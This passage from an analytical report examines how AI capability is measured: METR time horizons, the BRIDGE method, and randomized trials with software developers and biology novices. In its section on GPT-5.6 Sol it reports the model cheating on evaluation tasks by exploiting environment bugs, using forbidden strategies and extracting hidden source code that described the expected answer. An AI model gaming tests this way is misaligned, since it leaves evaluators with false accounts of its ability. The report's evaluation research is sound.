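| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7.6 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5.3 |

The adjustment for errors in human times is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out a correction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. He estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be too long, because an unusually large error can put a task among the longest.

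The private-only result raises the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Claude Opus 4.5, and simple checks found no sign that it had memorized those tasks. Barry thinks the difference probably just shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

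All these figures fall within METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 5 to 66 hours according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". But most of the alternatives that Barry tried give shorter recent 50% horizons than METR published, which suggests that METR's are more likely to be too high than too low.

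Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but by February it described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026).

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mainly on what counted as success. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

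| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | more than 270 | |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Each way of counting cheating estimates a different quantity. Suppose a system makes eight attempts at a task, cheats on four, solves it honestly on two and fails honestly on two. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the analyst discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 75% if cheating counts as success. The 25% rate estimates the chance that the system will solve the task within the rules, and the 75% rate estimates the chance that it will get a passing score by any means.

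None of the three measures how often the system would solve the task if it always tried to do so honestly. Counting cheating as failure understates this rate if the system could have solved some of those tasks properly. Discarding the attempts overstates it if the system cheats mainly when it is stuck. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

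METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to reach a judgment when a measurement fails, but the judgment can't count as independent evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was on trend, because METR used the trend to reach it.

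### Inferring human times from AI results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, reverse METR's approach and use AI systems' results to estimate how long tasks take people. They use the same formula as the Epoch index, but apply it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. They fitted it to results on METR's original 170 tasks and on four other benchmarks, without using any human times. They then used METR's human times to convert each task's difficulty, D, into minutes:

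log(human time) = slope × D + intercept

On METR's tasks, this straight line has an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time.

Liu and colleagues tested the conversion on two benchmarks whose human times they had not used. In SWE-bench Verified, annotators had sorted the tasks into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The typical predicted time rose with each band, and the predictions matched the bands better than direct guesses by two leading AI systems did. In Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded human times. But the R² was only 0.45, and the test included only challenges that at least one AI system had solved.

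These tests support the idea that human time predicts difficulty for AI on tasks outside METR's suite. They are weaker evidence that the relationship is a straight line. In the example with systems X, Y and Z, a straight line would account for 96% of the variation in task difficulty, even though difficulty hardly rises over a quarter of the range. So an R² of 0.81 is compatible with the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

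Liu and colleagues used the best system in each two-month period and found that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. They describe this as independent validation of METR's trend. It is partly independent because the newest system with METR results in their data is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The estimated horizons of later systems depend on their scores on other benchmarks, which could have implied much slower growth.

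But the conversion into minutes comes from METR's tasks and human times, so any error that affects all those times equally carries over to the converted estimates. Liu and colleagues also use METR's trend to argue that the conversion should be a straight line. They reason that if ability rises steadily and METR's horizons grow exponentially, the logarithm of human time must rise in proportion to difficulty. Using this conversion to confirm exponential growth is partly circular, though the straight line also fits METR's tasks, which gives it some separate support.

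The agreement also depends on the period compared. A six-month doubling time is close to METR's long-run figure of about seven months, but not to the roughly four months in METR's data since 2024. Over two years, horizons grow 16-fold if they double every six months and 64-fold if they double every four.

The latest horizons also differ in length. BRIDGE ranks Claude Opus 4.5 first, with a horizon of about two hours. METR's January 2026 estimate for the same system was about 5.3 hours, with a lower bound of 2.8 hours. The March correction would account for only a small part of this gap. A more likely cause is that Liu and colleagues had results for Claude Opus 4.5 on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and only at a medium setting. Testing it on all five benchmarks would show whether the gap comes from the missing results or from the conversion into minutes.

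## Benchmark scores compared with trials of real work

Randomized trials can show whether benchmark results carry over to ordinary work. METR ran one with experienced software developers in 2025, and Active Site, a research organisation, ran one with novices in a biology laboratory that summer. In both, AI helped much less than experts had predicted, although the models did well on benchmarks in the same subjects.

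A gap like this can arise because at least one measurement is wrong, or because the two measure different quantities, in which case both can be right. Perrin and Planck were estimating the same N, so the 14% gap between their results had to come from an error in at least one estimate. A benchmark score and a time saving are different quantities, so a gap between them may involve no error.

### METR's trial with developers

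*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor Pro.

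The trial measured the percentage change in completion time when AI was allowed.

| Source | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes with it, not the 76 the developers expected. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' time estimates from before the coin flip. The 19% figure corrects for this.

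### Test results on the trial's own tasks

The best models of the time could complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour. Neither number measures time saved, so the trial did not strictly contradict them. It did contradict the forecasts of the experts, who had in effect informally converted what they knew about AI into estimates of minutes saved.

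METR's *Research Update* (2025) investigated the gap by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects without human help. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged none ready to add to the project. Even the four that had passed the projects' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation.

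The 38% success rate suggests that the trial's tasks were not unusually hard for AI. They had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. With a one-hour horizon and an assumed slope of 0.6, METR's logistic curve predicts 46% success on tasks of that length. If contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own code, the tasks would count as 6.5 to 23 hours long, and the predicted success rate would be 13% to 25%. The observed rate is closer to 46%, though its margin of error also covers much of the 13% to 25% range.

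METR's figures suggest that poor code quality alone doesn't explain the slowdown. METR estimated that the AI's attempts would need 42 minutes of further work on average, or 26 minutes if they had passed the tests. The maintainers had needed about 78 minutes to do the tasks from scratch. Starting from the AI's code should therefore have saved 36 minutes, minus the time it takes to write instructions, wait and find the faults. Those steps would have to take about 51 minutes to make the total 19% longer than 78 minutes. In the trial's screen recordings, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, or only 12 minutes of a 93-minute task.

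The repair times may be too low, however. METR's staff estimated them by comparing the AI's code with the finished human solution, which a developer in the middle of a task doesn't have. Developers in the trial also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they often spent time using AI and then wrote the code themselves.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches (proposed changes to code) that five AI models had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. They approved only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary.

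METR divided each model's approval rate by the 68% baseline, so a model whose patches are approved 34% of the time scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the variation in their decisions. Some of the objections were about style, but others were about code that failed to fix the problem or broke something else.

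This is strong evidence that automated tests don't accurately measure how often AI produces acceptable code, because the comparison used the same models, issues and patches and changed only how the patches were judged.

METR also calculated time horizons from both sets of judgments.

| Model | Horizon from automated tests (min) | Horizon from maintainers (min) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 | 2 |
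| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 | 6 |

The error also changes the order of the models, moving GPT-5 from second place to level with the weakest model, because maintainers objected to the quality of its code especially often. The individual horizons are unstable, since SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths and METR had to extrapolate. METR is confident that the overall gap is large, but not that the two sets of horizons grow at different rates.

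Automated tests can also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI points out, developers write them to check one particular change. In a small check of 27 issues, METR's maintainers found only one where this had happened.

The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR also thinks better instructions could have prevented many of the rejections.

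### Other causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI did not use unwritten knowledge about the code. The slowdown was greater on tasks that developers knew better, which suggests that someone new to a project might have gained time. Two earlier experiments with artificial tasks found that AI made developers 21% and 56% faster. In the second, developers wrote a very basic web server, a kind of program that appears many times in AI models' training data.

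The trial's tasks were therefore unrepresentative of software work in general, but the benchmark tasks are too. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes differences that METR itself lists between its time-horizon tasks and real work. For example, a computer must be able to score every time-horizon task.

There is less evidence that the developers underused the models. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. But they did not try more elaborate methods, such as having a model produce many solutions and choosing the best, so better use of the same models might have helped.

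With only 16 developers, the interval starts just above zero, so the true effect could have been close to no change. But the whole interval lies far from the 38% or 39% saving that experts predicted, so low statistical power can't explain the gap between forecast and result.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers could use newer tools, including AI agents that work through a task on their own.

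| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. Still, if the two estimates are treated as independent, the change from 19% slower in the first trial to 18% faster among the returning developers is about 2.3 times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

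METR (2026) nevertheless calls the new data an unreliable signal. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants reported holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. AI would save 30% of the time overall, but the trial will measure 10% if the developer submits only the first six.

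Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

In this case the trial was the unreliable measure, at least of AI's effect on all of the developers' work. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low but can't determine by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an online re-analysis, arrives at a speed-up of about 20% using values deliberately chosen to favour a large effect, and does not present this figure as a best guess.

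### Three meanings of a speed-up

Even a perfect trial would not settle how much AI helps, because a speed-up can mean several things. In a note on how people change their work when they get access to AI, METR (2026) distinguishes the time saved on tasks people would have done anyway, the time saved on tasks they choose once they have AI, and the increase in the value of their work.

In one of METR's examples, writing a document takes an hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one with it. A developer who spends four hours a day on each produces 4 documents and 0.8 code changes a day without AI, and 4 of each with it. Suppose the value of a day's work is √(documents × code changes).

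| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the old mix of tasks | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.7 |
| Value of a day's work | 1.8 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Time for the new mix of tasks | 24 hours | 8 hours | 3.0 |

All three ratios describe the same developer and the same AI. The last is the highest because it includes code changes that nobody would have spent five hours on.

A survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 gave results in the same order. According to METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. People are poor judges of such effects. In the first trial, developers whom AI had slowed by 19% thought it had saved them 20% of their time. METR's staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

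Estimates from records of AI use are weighted towards the mix of tasks people do once they have AI. METR (2026) estimated from 5,305 transcripts that seven of its staff saved time by a factor of about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks for which they used Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Like companies' usage records, the transcripts cover only work that people chose to give to AI.

Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as before, which the maintainers' reviews give some reason to doubt.

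Differences in what is being estimated can explain why trials find smaller gains than surveys and transcripts, but not why developers in the first trial were slower when allowed to use AI. They were free not to use it, so if they had judged correctly when it would help, they would have been at least as fast as without it. They must therefore have misjudged this, unless they accepted slower work because it was easier, as some of them reported.

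### A trial with novices in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They worked alone on five practical tasks in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

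The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

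Hong and colleagues report that leading models of the same generation outperformed experts on written questions about biological knowledge, planning procedures and troubleshooting, and they selected the models for the trial partly by their scores on such tests. Written scores can't be formally converted into completion rates, but forecasts again provide an informal conversion. Before the results were known, biology specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core sequence. The ratio of these predictions, 2.25, is within the interval for the main outcome but well above both central estimates.

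### Explaining the gap in biology

Low statistical power matters much more in this trial than in the software trial. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

Suppose that doubled odds and no effect are equally likely beforehand. A trial with 36% power misses a doubling 64% of the time, and correctly finds no significant effect about 95% of the time when there is none. A non-significant result then lowers the probability of a doubling only from 0.50 to

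0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40

For tripled odds, the probability falls to 0.22. (This uses only the fact that the result was not significant. The slightly lower completion rate in the AI group counts a little further against a large effect.)

The AI group may also have benefited in ways that the main outcome was too coarse to detect. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. On one task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

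The evidence is mixed on whether participants failed to get information the models could have provided. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have checked one for problems. But participants who used AI more did not succeed significantly more often. That comparison is weak, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. The models also often gave participants incorrect information on one task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. A trial could separate these causes by having experts question the models and pass the answers to novices. If those novices did much better, the problem would be how participants used the models.

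The written tests differ from the work in the trial in two ways. Experts write the questions in technical language that a novice might not know how to use, and answering them requires no manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that participants needed to see how to do things as much as to read about them. The maintainers found that software tests give credit for poor work, but there is less support for that fault here, because Hong and colleagues offer no evidence that the written tests give credit for poor answers.

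The test and the trial also measure different things. A written test estimates how many questions a model can answer, while the trial estimates how much the model helps a novice who already has the internet. If a novice could find 80% of the necessary answers online and AI raised this to 90%, the novice would have only an eighth more answers. A model can therefore outscore experts on the test and still help novices only slightly.

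### Whether the trials were out of date

The opposite view is that trials are misleading and benchmarks are more accurate, because trials take so long that the models have improved by the time anyone reads the results. The first developer trial mostly used models that METR estimated to have horizons of an hour or less. By the spring of 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Hong and colleagues published about six months after their trial ended. If horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold in six months and about 11-fold in the roughly fourteen months from the end of their trial to October 2026.

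This is a good reason not to use either trial to estimate what current models can do. The second developer trial supports it, since its results moved towards a speed-up even though the most enthusiastic users were missing. Hong and colleagues also caution that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

But improvement in models after a trial can't explain a gap between test scores and real work when both involved models of the same date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a one-hour time horizon when using it slowed developers down. The maintainers' reviews showed a large gap for models released as late as September 2025. If anything, the maintainers' approval rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, although that result is not statistically significant and depends on which models METR includes.

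Recent studies of companies suggest that faster coding doesn't bring an equal increase in finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity but that the gains did not fully carry through to output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that developers write much more code with AI, but that their releases of new software do not increase as much. Both findings are consistent with the maintainers' objections to code that passes its tests.

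Recent evidence from inside AI companies could show whether the gap has narrowed, but outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information that Anthropic shared about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
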